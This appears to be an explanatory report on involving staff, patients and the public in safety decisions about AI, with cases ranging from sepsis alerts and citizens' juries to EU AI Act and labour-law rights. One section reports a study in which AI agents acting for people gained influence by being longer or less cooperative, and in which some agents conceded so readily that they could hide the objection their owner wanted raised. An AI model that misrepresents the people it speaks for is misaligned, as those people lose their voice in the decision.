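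The FDA later set up a Digital Health Advisory Committee for more technical questions. It first met on 20 and 21 November 2024 to discuss generative AI, which produces new text or images. According to FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024), the topics included how to test such devices before they go on sale, manage their risks and monitor them afterwards. MedTech Dive reports that the agency had by then authorised nearly 1,000 devices with AI, none of them generative. The committee could therefore advise before the FDA had authorised a generative device, when the rules are easiest to influence. Craven (2024), in *Generative AI*, notes that participants sometimes disagreed about what the FDA should do, which left the agency more room to choose.

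Even if the FDA accepts all of a committee's advice, that advice affects only which devices companies may sell and on what conditions. Each hospital decides whether to use a device and what staff must do when the device raises an alarm, so patients who want a say in those decisions have to persuade the hospital.

### Ireland's AI strategy

In Ireland, staff complain that they were the ones left out. The Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the public health service, launched its first national AI strategy, *AI for Care*, on 11 March 2026. The five-year strategy includes AI that reads scans, supports clinical decisions and writes up notes.

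Kevin Callinan, general secretary of the trade union Fórsa, later told The Irish Times that the HSE had consulted more than 30 organisations on the strategy and that "not one of them represented workers", although patients were consulted. A group of health unions had made a similar complaint at the launch, according to The Irish Times' *Health unions say HSE has 'ploughed ahead' with AI strategy* (2026). The unions did not oppose AI but wanted staff to share in designing it at every step. Fórsa sought an urgent meeting with the HSE's technology chief.

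Patients and other stakeholders helped develop Ireland's AI for Care strategy, according to the Department of Health's launch statement, *Minister for Health publishes Ireland’s first national AI for Care Strategy*. Damien McCallion, the HSE's technology chief, told Digital Health (*Ireland publishes national AI strategy for healthcare*) that the needs of patients, healthcare providers and the public had shaped the strategy and that it would evolve. The HSE and the department also say that AI will support clinicians, not replace them, and give staff more time with patients.

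None of these statements contradicts Callinan. Managers can consider staff's needs without asking the staff, and a promise to keep jobs does not settle what those jobs will involve. Some of the 30 organisations may have had doctors or nurses as members. A professional college could offer their clinical knowledge but, unlike a union, would not usually have a mandate to negotiate their working conditions.

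The HSE still has time to involve the unions, because it planned to follow the strategy with an implementation framework. The framework could matter more to a nurse than the strategy if it specifies who checks an AI's output and who is responsible for it. Callinan wants a named person in command of every consequential decision. He also said that the last public pay deal provided for consultation on new technology but that Fórsa had not been part of any central consultation, so such a clause is evidently not enough by itself.

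Another Irish body, HIQA, which sets standards for health and social care, took a more open approach. It held a six-week public consultation on its draft guidance for using AI safely and invited comments from staff, patients, families and carers.

### Earlier alerts or fewer false ones

Staff and patients can want different things from the same system. Suppose patients want sepsis alerts as early as possible, while nurses want fewer false alarms. The hospital can set the risk score that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more cases, usually sooner, but also flags more patients who do not have sepsis.

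The figures below are an illustration, not data from a real hospital. Of 1,000 patients, 20 have sepsis and 980 do not.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert | 90% | 70% |
| Cases found | 20 × 0.90 = 18 | 20 × 0.70 = 14 |
| Cases missed | 2 | 6 |
| Share of other patients who trigger an alert | 20% | 5% |
| False alerts | 980 × 0.20 = 196 | 980 × 0.05 = 49 |
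| Total alerts | 214 | 63 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 8% | 22% |

The lower threshold finds four more cases but produces 147 more false alerts, or about 37 for each extra case. If a nurse spends ten minutes on every alert, the extra alerts take about 25 hours, more than six hours for each extra case. Patients may consider this well worth the time, but nurses may object that it leaves them less time for other patients, some of whom are also seriously ill.

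The table assumes that staff respond to every alert, which they may not do if 92% are false. Suppose they respond to every alert under the higher threshold but skip some under the lower one, missing true and false alerts at the same rate. If they respond to fewer than 78% (14 ÷ 18) of the alerts under the lower threshold, they would find fewer cases than under the higher one, and patients would be worse off with the threshold they argued for. Nurses can warn of this, and the hospital can test it by running the lower threshold for a few weeks and counting how many alerts staff respond to.

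Duke's clinicians faced a similar choice. They prioritized the share of alerts that were correct, and agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. Clinical leaders then reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold. At the score they chose, about 20% of alerts were correct, close to the higher threshold in the table. They had good reason to worry about false alarms because the earlier pop-ups had failed. But the people who could be harmed by a missed case took no part in the choice. An emergency department with 200 visits a day, like Duke's, would see the example's 1,000 patients in five days, so even the lower threshold would produce fewer than two alerts an hour on average, though more at busy times.

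A better model can ease the conflict between catching more sepsis cases and limiting false alarms. AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* describes a system used at five American hospitals. It identified 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. A hospital with that system would still have to choose the threshold for an alert.

Before they can settle on one, the patients, nurses and managers have to agree on several things:

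- **What counts as a case.** Experts often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, so a broader definition could turn some of the "false" alerts into true ones.
- **How many false alerts are acceptable for each extra case found.** The 37 in this example comes from arithmetic, but whether it is too many is a judgment about other people's time and risk.
- **What an alert leads to.** A false alert costs a patient little if the nurse only checks the chart, and considerably more if it leads to a blood test or unnecessary antibiotics.
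- **Who provides the time.** Managers who choose the lower threshold without adding staff have decided that other patients will wait.
- **Who answers for the missed cases.** The hospital knows in advance that either threshold will miss some, so it would be unfair to blame the nurse on duty for them.

They may find that they can use two thresholds instead of one. A score above the lower threshold could prompt a nurse to repeat the patient's temperature and blood pressure at the next round, and only a score above the higher one would require a call to the physician. Patients would get earlier attention and physicians fewer interruptions, but nurses would have 151 extra patients to recheck, so the nurses would need to agree to the arrangement or get more staff.

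## How can civil society and the public take part in technical safety decisions?

The public can judge which risks are acceptable, who should bear them, and when a person must answer for a decision. Other questions, such as how many strokes a diagnostic program misses, need measurement, but the results cannot show which risks are worth taking. Although neurologists know far more about strokes than their patients do, that gives them no special authority to decide whether faster diagnosis for most patients is worth a few more missed strokes.

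Technical questions are often hard to separate from value judgments. Suppose two programs each assess 1,000 people, of whom 100 have had a stroke. The first misses 40 strokes and raises 10 false alarms, while the second misses 10 strokes and raises 40 false alarms. Both are 95% accurate. To say which is safer, someone has to decide how much worse a missed stroke is than a false alarm, and researchers need that decision before they can choose what to measure. Deciding how much testing to require is also partly a value judgment, because a longer trial finds rarer errors but delays a device that might help people. If the public joins only after experts have chosen the measures, the experts will already have made some judgments that the public could have made.

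### How a citizens' jury works

A citizens' jury is a small group of people, chosen to reflect the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and report a judgment. Ned Crosby, who founded the Jefferson Center in the United States, came up with the idea in 1971. In February 2019, two juries met in Manchester and Coventry to consider whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate.

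The British government had asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute to write guidance on explaining AI decisions. The ICO and a patient safety research centre in Manchester commissioned the juries. *Project explAIn* (ICO, 2019) gives the regulator's account, and *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) gives the researchers' account. The table draws on both.

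| Step | What organisers should do | What happened in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Get a question from a body that can act on the answer | The ICO needed public views for its guidance |
| Recruitment | Choose people who reflect the population and have no special stake, and pay them | 451 people applied, and the organisers chose 18 for each jury and paid them £500 plus £25 in expenses |
| Balanced evidence | Invite witnesses from each side and have outsiders check the material | One witness argued for accuracy and one for explanations, others were neutral, and a panel of three looked for bias |
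| Questioning | Let jurors question the witnesses | Jurors questioned them in person or by video |
| Deliberation | Give jurors time to argue in small groups | Jurors spent two of the five days on four scenarios and voted anonymously |
| Report | Let jurors state their conclusions themselves | Each jury wrote a report in its own words |
| Official reply | Say publicly which findings will change the decision, and why | The ICO published the findings and how it planned to use them |

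The organisers matched the jurors to England's census on age, sex, ethnicity and education, and to an earlier survey on comfort with automated decisions. Still, 32 of the 36 came through a job website, and only 22 had work. The pay made it easier for people on low incomes to give up five days, but a nurse or controller with a full-time job would have needed to take leave.

The mandate limited the juries more than the recruitment did. In every scenario, jurors chose among three automated systems and did not have the option of leaving the decision to a person.

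### What the two juries chose

System A was 75% accurate and gave a full explanation of each decision. System B was 85% accurate and gave a partial explanation, and system C was 95% accurate and gave none. The organisers invented these figures to give the jurors a clear choice. The votes of the two juries together were:

| Scenario | A: full explanation | B: partial explanation | C: no explanation |
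|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical scenarios, most jurors thought that a quick, correct decision mattered most and that explanations could come later. One group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". In the other two scenarios, jurors wanted explanations so that people could challenge a decision, improve their chances next time or detect bias. They also doubted that there was always one best person for a job, which made accuracy less meaningful.

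Juries in both cities strongly preferred accuracy in medicine, but they disagreed about job applicants. Manchester's jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose B. Two juries can hear the same evidence and reach different conclusions, so a regulator should be wary of relying on just one.

The votes are weaker evidence of a difference between medical and other uses than they appear, because jurors also heard from different kinds of witnesses. In the medical scenarios, they heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker at a stroke charity. In the other scenarios, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems instead of being subject to them. Testimony from a rejected job applicant or a former offender might have changed some votes.

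The ICO acknowledged other limits. Some experts consider the trade-off false, because there are ways to explain highly accurate systems and a simple model sometimes performs as well as a complex one. The organisers also didn't tell jurors how reliably the systems would work in changed conditions. And the questions may have encouraged jurors to think of the 95 people in 100 who get a correct decision from system C rather than the five who get a wrong one. Business and public sector representatives who later discussed the results asked whether jurors would have voted the same way if they had imagined being misdiagnosed.

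The survey *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* found a similar result using a different method. Doubt about the trade-off remains because the survey's participants also read that more accurate AI is often less explainable.

The biggest gap for safety-critical work is that the jurors judged explanations mainly from the patient's side. Duke's clinical leaders also put accuracy first with Sepsis Watch, and Duke's nurses then faced questions about scores they could not explain. Participants in the ICO's later discussions also suggested that a health professional may need an explanation more than a patient does. One Coventry juror did warn that doctors might follow a machine that was almost always right even when it was wrong, especially if it gave no reasons. The jury's task was to make a value judgment, but a hospital could test this prediction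 by planting errors in a simulation.

Other juries have considered when a person must stay involved. According to RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI*, jurors who discussed police stop-and-search wanted some human oversight of every AI decision. Those who discussed healthcare worried that AI would lack empathy. A jury asked about accuracy and explanations could easily miss that concern, so the choice of question can matter as much as the choice of jurors.

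The 2019 juries had some influence. Jurors met policymakers at a workshop that May, according to HeRC, a health research centre in Manchester. In its guidance, the ICO tells organisations to consider the context when they explain AI decisions, which matches the juries' main conclusion. But the ICO had also consulted industry, which broadly agreed, so it is hard to say how much the jurors changed the guidance. Official bodies can also use a jury's findings mainly to improve their publicity. NIHR ARC Greater Manchester's *Citizens’ Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic* reports that insights from later juries informed public awareness campaigns, and that an advisory board used them to recommend changes to how a national patient record scheme communicated with the public.

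### Nuclear waste and the right to refuse

Municipalities in Sweden and Finland could refuse to host the repository for their country's spent nuclear fuel, whereas a citizens' jury can only advise. Sweden's nuclear industry at first treated site selection as mainly a question of geology, and local people protested against its test drilling in the 1980s. In the early 1990s, the industry's waste company, SKB, wrote to every municipality to ask for volunteers (Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management*, 2007). Voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, rejected the idea in local referendums, and SKB looked elsewhere.

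In 2009 SKB chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, as the site for the repository. Forsmark already had a nuclear power plant. SKB applied for permission in 2011. The municipal council voted 38 to 7 in favour on 13 October 2020, and the government approved the repository in 2022.

The council had funding, independent technical advice and time, which most participants in AI projects lack. Sweden's nuclear waste fund, which the reactor owners pay into, covered the cost of the municipality's own review organisation. The council could also draw on technical advice from outside SKB. The radiation safety authority endorsed the plans in January 2018 after its own review (Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Final repository for radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel*), and NucNet reports that an international expert group commented on long-term safety at the state's request. The council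 had 11 years between the choice of Forsmark and the vote, so its members could wait for assessments by geologists who did not work for SKB instead of having to become geologists themselves.

The council's freedom to refuse was limited in practice. Östhammar Municipality (2024) has 22,400 inhabitants, and two of its largest private employers are the nuclear plant and SKB. The municipality would also receive compensation if the government approved the repository. According to *Swedish community votes ‘yes’ for a Geological Disposal Facility*, 82% of respondents supported the plans in a poll earlier in 2020, but it is hard to know how many would have done so in a town with other employers.

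MKG, an office that reviews nuclear waste plans for environmental groups, objected in *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* that the council had voted before the government asked it to. The municipality says it wants the conditions for a permit to be clear before it uses its veto. Yet the authority and the environmental court were due to set conditions only after the government's decision, so by voting when it did, the council gave up its strongest means of influencing those conditions.

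Finland asked its municipality much earlier than Sweden did. Investigators found four suitable sites, and the waste company, Posiva, chose Olkiluoto in Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear plant. A working party discussed the plans at 21 meetings over two years. The council voted 20 to 7 in favour in January 2000, the government approved the decision in principle, and Parliament ratified it on 18 May 2001 (NEA, *Stepwise decision making*, 2020). An early veto is easier to use because the company has spent less money and can still go elsewhere, but the council has to decide with less evidence. Eurajoki's process was also less open than Sweden's, because researchers could not see the working party's minutes until after a court ruling in 2006.

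A local veto over a nuclear waste repository does not carry over well to software. A repository stays in one place, so it is fairly clear whose consent is needed, even if neighbouring towns and future generations have no vote. The same stroke software might run in 100 hospitals. If people in Manchester vetoed it, the manufacturer could still sell it in Coventry, and someone from Manchester who had a stroke while visiting Coventry would still be subject to it. If any city could veto the software everywhere, one refusal would deny it to patients who wanted it.

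A veto over local use would be more workable. People in Manchester could not stop the manufacturer from selling the software, but they could refuse to let their hospital's version act without a doctor's approval. Their consent would also have to cover updates because, unlike a repository, which is meant to stay as it was approved, software can change in a week. Few software projects could wait 11 years for a decision. Sweden's funding of independent advice would be easier to copy, for example through a small charge on each contract for safety-critical AI.

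### Mapping how a system could cause harm

Civil society groups can also help to look for hazards. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, treats accidents as failures of control and has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, such as a patient's death or a wrongful refusal of benefits.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back.
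3. Look for unsafe control actions. These are actions that could lead to a loss in bad conditions because someone takes them at the wrong time or in the wrong way, or fails to take them when needed.
4. Work out scenarios in which an unsafe action would happen and cause the loss.

For a sepsis alert, an unsafe control action could be a nurse failing to cancel a wrong order. The analysts would then ask why she might not cancel it, and whether anyone would find out. The first step, listing the losses to prevent, is a value judgment, because a hospital that lists only missed sepsis will not look for ways to prevent needless treatment.

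Insiders and safety experts usually do this analysis. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) brought in outsiders to study Avola, a program that applies written legal rules to help caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The city describes Avola in a public register of its algorithms, and the researchers wanted to know how much of the system people could reconstruct from that description.

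Eight people took part in the study: four municipal staff, two people from civil society organisations, and two staff of the municipal ombudsman, who handles citizens' disputes with the city. Six joined the mapping workshops, where the researchers gave each a large printed map based mostly on the register. Participants spent 40 minutes correcting their maps alone and another 40 comparing their corrections. The researchers then merged the six maps and did the STPA themselves.

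Each group added different things to the map:

- **Civil society staff** added other ways to complain, including the data protection authority and the courts. They asked who had carried out the city's risk assessments and whether these still applied to the current version of the software.
- **Municipal staff** added the politicians who commission such systems and approve them on the basis of the risk assessments.
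- **Ombudsman staff** added the least, mainly counsellors and support organisations that citizens might turn to. One observed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

These contributions changed the hazard analysis. According to the register, a caseworker always makes the final decision. A civil society participant pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide, such as a shortage of time or having to justify any disagreement with the program to quality assurance staff. An ombudsman's employee worried about out-of-date personal data. The researchers combined these points into a scenario in which old data produce a wrong recommendation, the caseworker trusts it, and a citizen loses benefits. Melissa Beebe described similar pressure to follow her hospital's sepsis alert.

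A second scenario began with a participant's doubts about how the city handled complaints, which went to the caseworker responsible for the case. A risk assessment stated that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. If nobody counted the errors or compared the complaints, the developer might never learn of a repeated fault. Experts who study only the software could easily miss this problem.

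The researchers say that the register alone would not have revealed these scenarios. That is a fairly low standard, because safety experts would normally also interview staff and read internal documents, as these researchers did. Nobody ran a separate analysis without the outsiders, so the study cannot show how much a competent expert team would have missed. The study also included no developers, caseworkers or benefit claimants, and its scenarios describe possible failures rather than observed ones. A hospital that tried this method should include a nurse and a patient in the workshops and let them help choose the losses in the first step.

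### Public comment and standards committees

Governments more often ask for written comments, which cost less than a jury and are open to anyone. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares how three countries did this for AI policy. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI, the United States 326 on models whose parameters anyone can download, and Colombia 73 on its plan for adopting AI.

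Colombia gave people just over a week to comment on its draft, and one respondent had difficulty finding it. Academics made up 57.5% of respondents, while civil society organisations sent only three responses (4.1%). In the United States, individuals submitted 74% of comments, but the government asked nine main questions with 52 parts, and most respondents answered only a few. Australia allowed two months for comments and also held 11 roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants.

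The authors judged that all three governments had acknowledged the comments but none had really been responsive. The evidence is strongest for Colombia, which published its final plan six days after comments closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told the authors that it had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but the plan didn't show which. The judgement seems harsh on Australia, which set up a temporary expert group that respondents had asked for and published a reply linking their concerns to planned measures.

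Aaronson and Moreno also criticise the low participation, less than 1% of each population. I think who responded matters more. The two British juries had only 36 members, but the organisers chose them to resemble the population, while people who answer a government notice choose themselves. A thousand more comments from AI companies and their critics would not make a consultation representative. An unrepresentative consultation could still be useful, because a single maintenance technician might identify a hazard that nobody else has noticed. Officials should therefore look for new information and good arguments in the comments, and not count them like votes. They should also say what they did with each serious point, as EASA does in other aviation rulemakings.

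Much of the detail comes later, in technical standards that turn a phrase like "acceptable risk" into tests and documents. The committees that write these standards consist mostly of volunteers whose employers pay for their time and travel. A committee might hold two five-day meetings a year and a two-hour call every fortnight, which would take each member more than three working weeks a year, before any reading or travel. A manufacturer can treat that time as a business expense because the standard will affect its products, but a patients' charity with four employees would have to give up other work.

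The European Union helps fund a few organisations that represent consumers, workers and environmental interests in European standards work, though national standards bodies cast the votes. Newcomers, in Europe or elsewhere, need more than travel money because they have to understand the technical drafts and stay involved for the years a standard can take. Several charities could share one paid specialist, who would consult their members on the value judgments and argue for the members' views in the committee.

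### AI agents as representatives

AI agents might make it easier for people to take part by speaking for them in more discussions than they could attend. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. The team came from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, which has an interest in AI being useful for this.

In the main experiment, 746 Americans each tried three ways of deciding how to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for speaking directly, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants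 rated being represented by an agent about as fair as speaking for themselves.

According to the paper's summary, agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, but that figure matches only one of the three satisfaction measures. The published effect sizes imply about 58% on the direct comparison and 40% on ratings given during the discussions. Satisfaction was higher with the agents than with the single AI on all three measures.

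Other results are less reassuring about using agents in safety decisions. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents had more influence on the final budget if they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. The AI model behind an agent also affected its influence. People who could afford a better model or knew how to instruct it might therefore get more of what they wanted, much as companies with more staff do on a standards committee. About 80% of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation.

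Agents may also agree too easily. When the researchers first asked them to write policies in ordinary language, every discussion ended as early as it could because the agents already agreed. To produce lasting disagreement, the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority meant less for another. One participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". In a real safety review, an agent that gave way politely could hide the objection its owner wanted to raise.

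The experiment did not include group discussion, so it cannot show whether agents are better or worse than a citizens' jury. Participants asked to imagine that comparison were evenly split. The experiment also did not test whether agents can explain a technical hazard correctly, represent people who are not used to online surveys, or handle the confidential information that the authors hope agents could discuss. It measured people's satisfaction with a budget but did not measure whether the resulting decisions were safer.

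## What gives participants power over the decision?

Participants have power over a decision if it cannot go ahead without them, or if ignoring them has bad consequences for the decision-maker. A hospital that wants its sepsis alert to order blood tests might have to deal with any of the five sources of influence below, though the first two leave the decision with the hospital.

| Source of influence | Who can invoke it | When | What happens if the decision-maker ignores it |
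|---|---|---|---|
| Right to information | Workers or their representatives | Before use, or on request | A court can order disclosure and an authority may impose a fine, but the project can continue afterwards |
| Right to be consulted | Usually elected representatives | While the plans can still change | A court can order the consultation, after which the employer may reject every proposal |
| Bargained agreement | The union or staff council that signed it | During negotiations, and later if the employer breaks it | Arbitration, a court order or sometimes a strike |
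| Regulator's hold point | The regulator | At the stage it has named | Going ahead is unlawful and can cost the company its licence |
| Veto | A body that the law names | Before final permission | The project has no valid permission |

A hold point gives participants only indirect power. For example, British nuclear site licences let the regulator divide a change to a plant into stages and forbid the company to begin the next stage without the regulator's consent. Operators can send the regulator evidence that a display is confusing, but they cannot make it withhold consent. They have more power if the regulator insists on seeing how working crews performed, because the company then needs their cooperation. Participants rarely have a veto, and the clearest examples are the municipal councils that could refuse a nuclear waste repository.

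### Oversight and information under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which it identifies by their use or by the product they belong to. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop or sell these systems, to make human oversight possible. As far as is appropriate, the person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also help that person stay aware of the tendency to rely on such systems too much.

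Article 14's requirements apply to the product. The maker of a sepsis alert would have to include a way to cancel a blood test, but the article does not stop a hospital from disciplining a nurse who cancels one. Article 26 goes a little further by requiring the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital would struggle to meet that requirement if it made a nurse responsible for oversight but required a physician's permission for every override. Neither article gives nurses a part in the design. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance.

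Article 26(7) requires an employer, before using a high-risk system at work, to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to it. An employer that fails to do so risks a court order and a fine, according to *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a guide for companies in Germany by the law firm Covington. The act sets the maximum fine at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for smaller companies.

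Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers, but not to get their consent. A hospital could announce on Friday that the alert will order tests from Monday, hear every nurse object, and go ahead without breaching the article. The European Parliament proposed a stronger duty in 2023. According to the HR Policy Association, an employers' group, that draft required employers to consult workers' representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement", though employers would not have had to reach one.

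The duty to inform may also not cover some people in a control room or on a ward. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #17* (2024) lists mostly hiring, promotion, and staff monitoring as high-risk workplace uses. A nurse who works with a diagnostic program may not count as "subject to" it, although it changes her job. The European Commission's *Recital 92*, from the act's introductory text, confirms that other European and national rights to consultation remain in place. Workers' influence therefore depends mostly on those rights.

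The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed both articles. According to the National Law Review, the rules would otherwise have applied to the first group in the table from 2 August 2026.

| Type of high-risk system | Example | When Articles 14 and 26(7) apply |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | Software that evaluates nurses' performance, or a safety component of the electricity supply | From 2 December 2027 |
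| Products under general EU safety law (Annex I, Section A) | AI in a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| Products with their own separate regime (Annex I, Section B) | AI in an aircraft or, since the 2026 changes, in machinery | Not directly; the rules for that product have to cover oversight |

The act covers a system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that installs an alert in 2027 and does not change its design might therefore never have to meet these duties. This gives hospitals a reason to buy early and vendors a reason to describe each update as minor.

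### German works councils

Employees in Germany can elect a works council in any establishment with at least five employees. The council is separate from the unions, although its members often belong to one. The Works Constitution Act (Federal Ministry of Justice translation) requires employers to inform the council of plans to use AI and to consult it early enough for its suggestions to affect those plans. Employers also need the council's agreement on some subjects, including rules for employees' conduct, devices that monitor staff, and measures to protect their health.

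The right over monitoring is probably the most useful of these for AI. According to Freshfields, the Federal Labour Court applies it to any device capable of monitoring staff, whatever the employer intends. A sepsis alert that records how quickly each nurse responds would probably be covered, so the council could withhold agreement until the hospital had settled who may see those records. The council has no comparable right over how many septic patients the alert may miss, because the act protects employees, not patients. A council worried about missed cases might have to raise them in a negotiation that is legally about monitoring.

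The court's test also doesn't cover some uses of AI. In 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court ruled against a works council whose employer had told staff to use ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts in a web browser, so the employer received no data about them, and the court found that the employer was not monitoring them.

Brenscheidt (2026), in *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*, tells employers that co-determination is "a veto right, not a consultation right". The employer cannot proceed alone, but the works council cannot block a project indefinitely, because either side can take a dispute to a conciliation committee. Both sides appoint the same number of members, and a labour court chooses the independent chair if they cannot agree on one. The chair votes only in a second round, held if the first is tied. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement between the two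 sides. While the dispute lasts, the council can ask a court to stop the rollout, and Covington warns that a court may find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system.

The act also treats an expert as necessary when a council has to assess AI, which settles an argument councils often had with employers about whether they needed outside help. The two sides still have to agree on the details, and the employer pays.

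Many German hospitals fall outside this law because it excludes church charities and establishments run directly by public authorities, which have other forms of staff representation. The law may change, since the governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI while respecting co-determination. It expects employers' associations and unions to develop the proposals.

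Elsewhere in Europe, formal rights have not ensured much discussion. TransFormWork 2 (2026), a project of unions and employers in seven EU countries other than Germany, examined AI in health and four other sectors and found that insufficient consultation was common.

### What American unions can bargain over

American law requires most private employers to bargain in good faith with their employees' union over pay, hours and working conditions, though neither side has to agree. A nurses' union can generally insist on negotiating the workload that an AI alert creates, discipline for overriding it, and the use of the alert's records to judge staff. It usually cannot insist on negotiating the choice of product. The union may raise that choice, but it may not hold up a whole contract over it. It also has no bargaining relationship with the vendor that designs the product.

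The boundary is uncertain for AI, because changing the alert threshold is a clinical decision that also changes workload. Littler's *Labor Organizing And AI* (2025), written by employers' lawyers, advises unionized companies to prepare to bargain if an AI tool could materially affect working conditions.

If talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can usually put its last offer into effect. The union can strike, but many contracts forbid strikes during their term, and a hospital's union must give ten days' notice. Some contracts also reserve decisions about technology to management. Federal employees have less leverage because they cannot legally strike and their agencies may decline to negotiate about the technology used in their work. The agencies generally must still bargain over arrangements for staff harmed by that technology. Air traffic controllers are federal employees, so their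 union has little legal power to demand a part in designing a system such as SMART.

Bargaining rights also depend on enforcement. In 2025 the acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law for private employers, withdrew a memo on how electronic monitoring and algorithmic management can interfere with workers' rights. Littler reports that the board had only two active members at the time, too few to decide cases.

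A contract can give workers more power over a decision than the law does. The nurses' contract at UC Davis let Melissa Beebe request a formal discussion of the BioButton sensor, and the pilot went ahead afterwards. By contrast, the contract that dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified in February 2025 continues a ban on fully automated port equipment. The ban settles part of the function allocation for as long as the contract lasts, which consultation alone would not do. It could also keep out a machine that would make the docks safer. The dockworkers' union has said little in public about AI (Mills Rodrigo, 2025, *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI*), so its public statements are a poor guide to its bargaining power.

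Unions have had less success with legislation on the same question. The Teamsters and their allies twice got California's legislature to pass a bill requiring a human driver aboard self-driving trucks, but the governor vetoed it both times. Colorado's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025.

A clause on a sepsis alert could address the rules that worried Beebe. It might protect nurses from discipline for overriding the alert if they record an honest clinical reason, and prohibit the hospital from letting the alert order tests until the union has agreed to the resulting workload. Because these terms concern discipline and workload, a union would have a good case for insisting on negotiating both.

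### Speed, cost and responsibility

Employers object that such rights cause delays. GÖRG's *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025) states that negotiations with works councils over software typically take months and delay new technology. This objection is serious in a hospital, because if an alert saves lives, delaying it by six months will lead to some deaths, even if nobody can identify which ones the alert would have prevented.

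However, the law firm GÖRG adds that employers and works councils usually argue about data protection, so much of the delay may have little to do with whether the system is safe. A regional court in Hesse has since limited such disputes by ruling that a conciliation committee cannot impose terms on data protection, though the works council keeps its right to information about it (Simmons & Simmons, *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law*).

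Unions argue that hearing objections early saves time. The FAA's STARS project, which ran years late after the agency skipped early trials with controllers, partly supports this. That is a reason to consult people early, but it does not show that they need a veto.

Participation also costs money, including pay for experts and for nurses who cover for colleagues attending meetings, as well as the cost of the meetings themselves. Large hospitals can afford this more easily than small ones. Employers and unions could reduce the cost by sharing one assessment of a product among all the hospitals that buy it and negotiating only staffing and roles locally.

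Managers also argue that whoever is held responsible for a decision should make it. If the alert misses a septic patient, the family will probably sue the hospital, not the works council. The union can reply that nurses are held responsible too, because they can lose their jobs or licences over a wrong override. This reply is convincing for task allocation and discipline, where staff bear much of the consequence, but weaker for the choice between two vendors with equally good products.

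The same disagreement appeared in the EESC, a body of employers, unions and civil society groups that advises the EU. The committee called for stronger consultation rules when employers introduce high-risk AI. Its employers' group proposed a counter-opinion, which lost by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, wants a separate directive that would provide for access to outside experts and "negotiated solutions".

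### What participants need to use their rights

A nurse who has a right to be consulted but no time off for it will have to read the test report in her own time, and may not read it at all. German works council members keep their pay while they do council work, and larger establishments must release some of them entirely from their ordinary jobs. Patient representatives have no such arrangement by default, so a hospital should pay them for preparation as well as for meetings.

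Participants also need enough training to ask useful questions. A representative should be able to see why a program that is 95% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms, and to ask which patients the test left out, but she does not have to know how to build a model.

Test results given to participants should include failures as well as averages. For a sepsis alert, they should cover missed cases and false alarms for each ward and shift, the version tested, and what staff did when the alert was wrong. The AI Act will require providers to tell deployers how accurate a high-risk system is, so the hospital should have at least some of this information to pass on. Union Syndicale's *Worker Protection Under The EU AI ACT* also recommends asking early for the system's logs, which can show that an input error caused a bad decision.

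Participants need an expert from outside the project to help them interpret the results. The expert should report to the participants, even if the employer pays, because a consultant who hopes to work for the vendor later has a reason to soften criticism.

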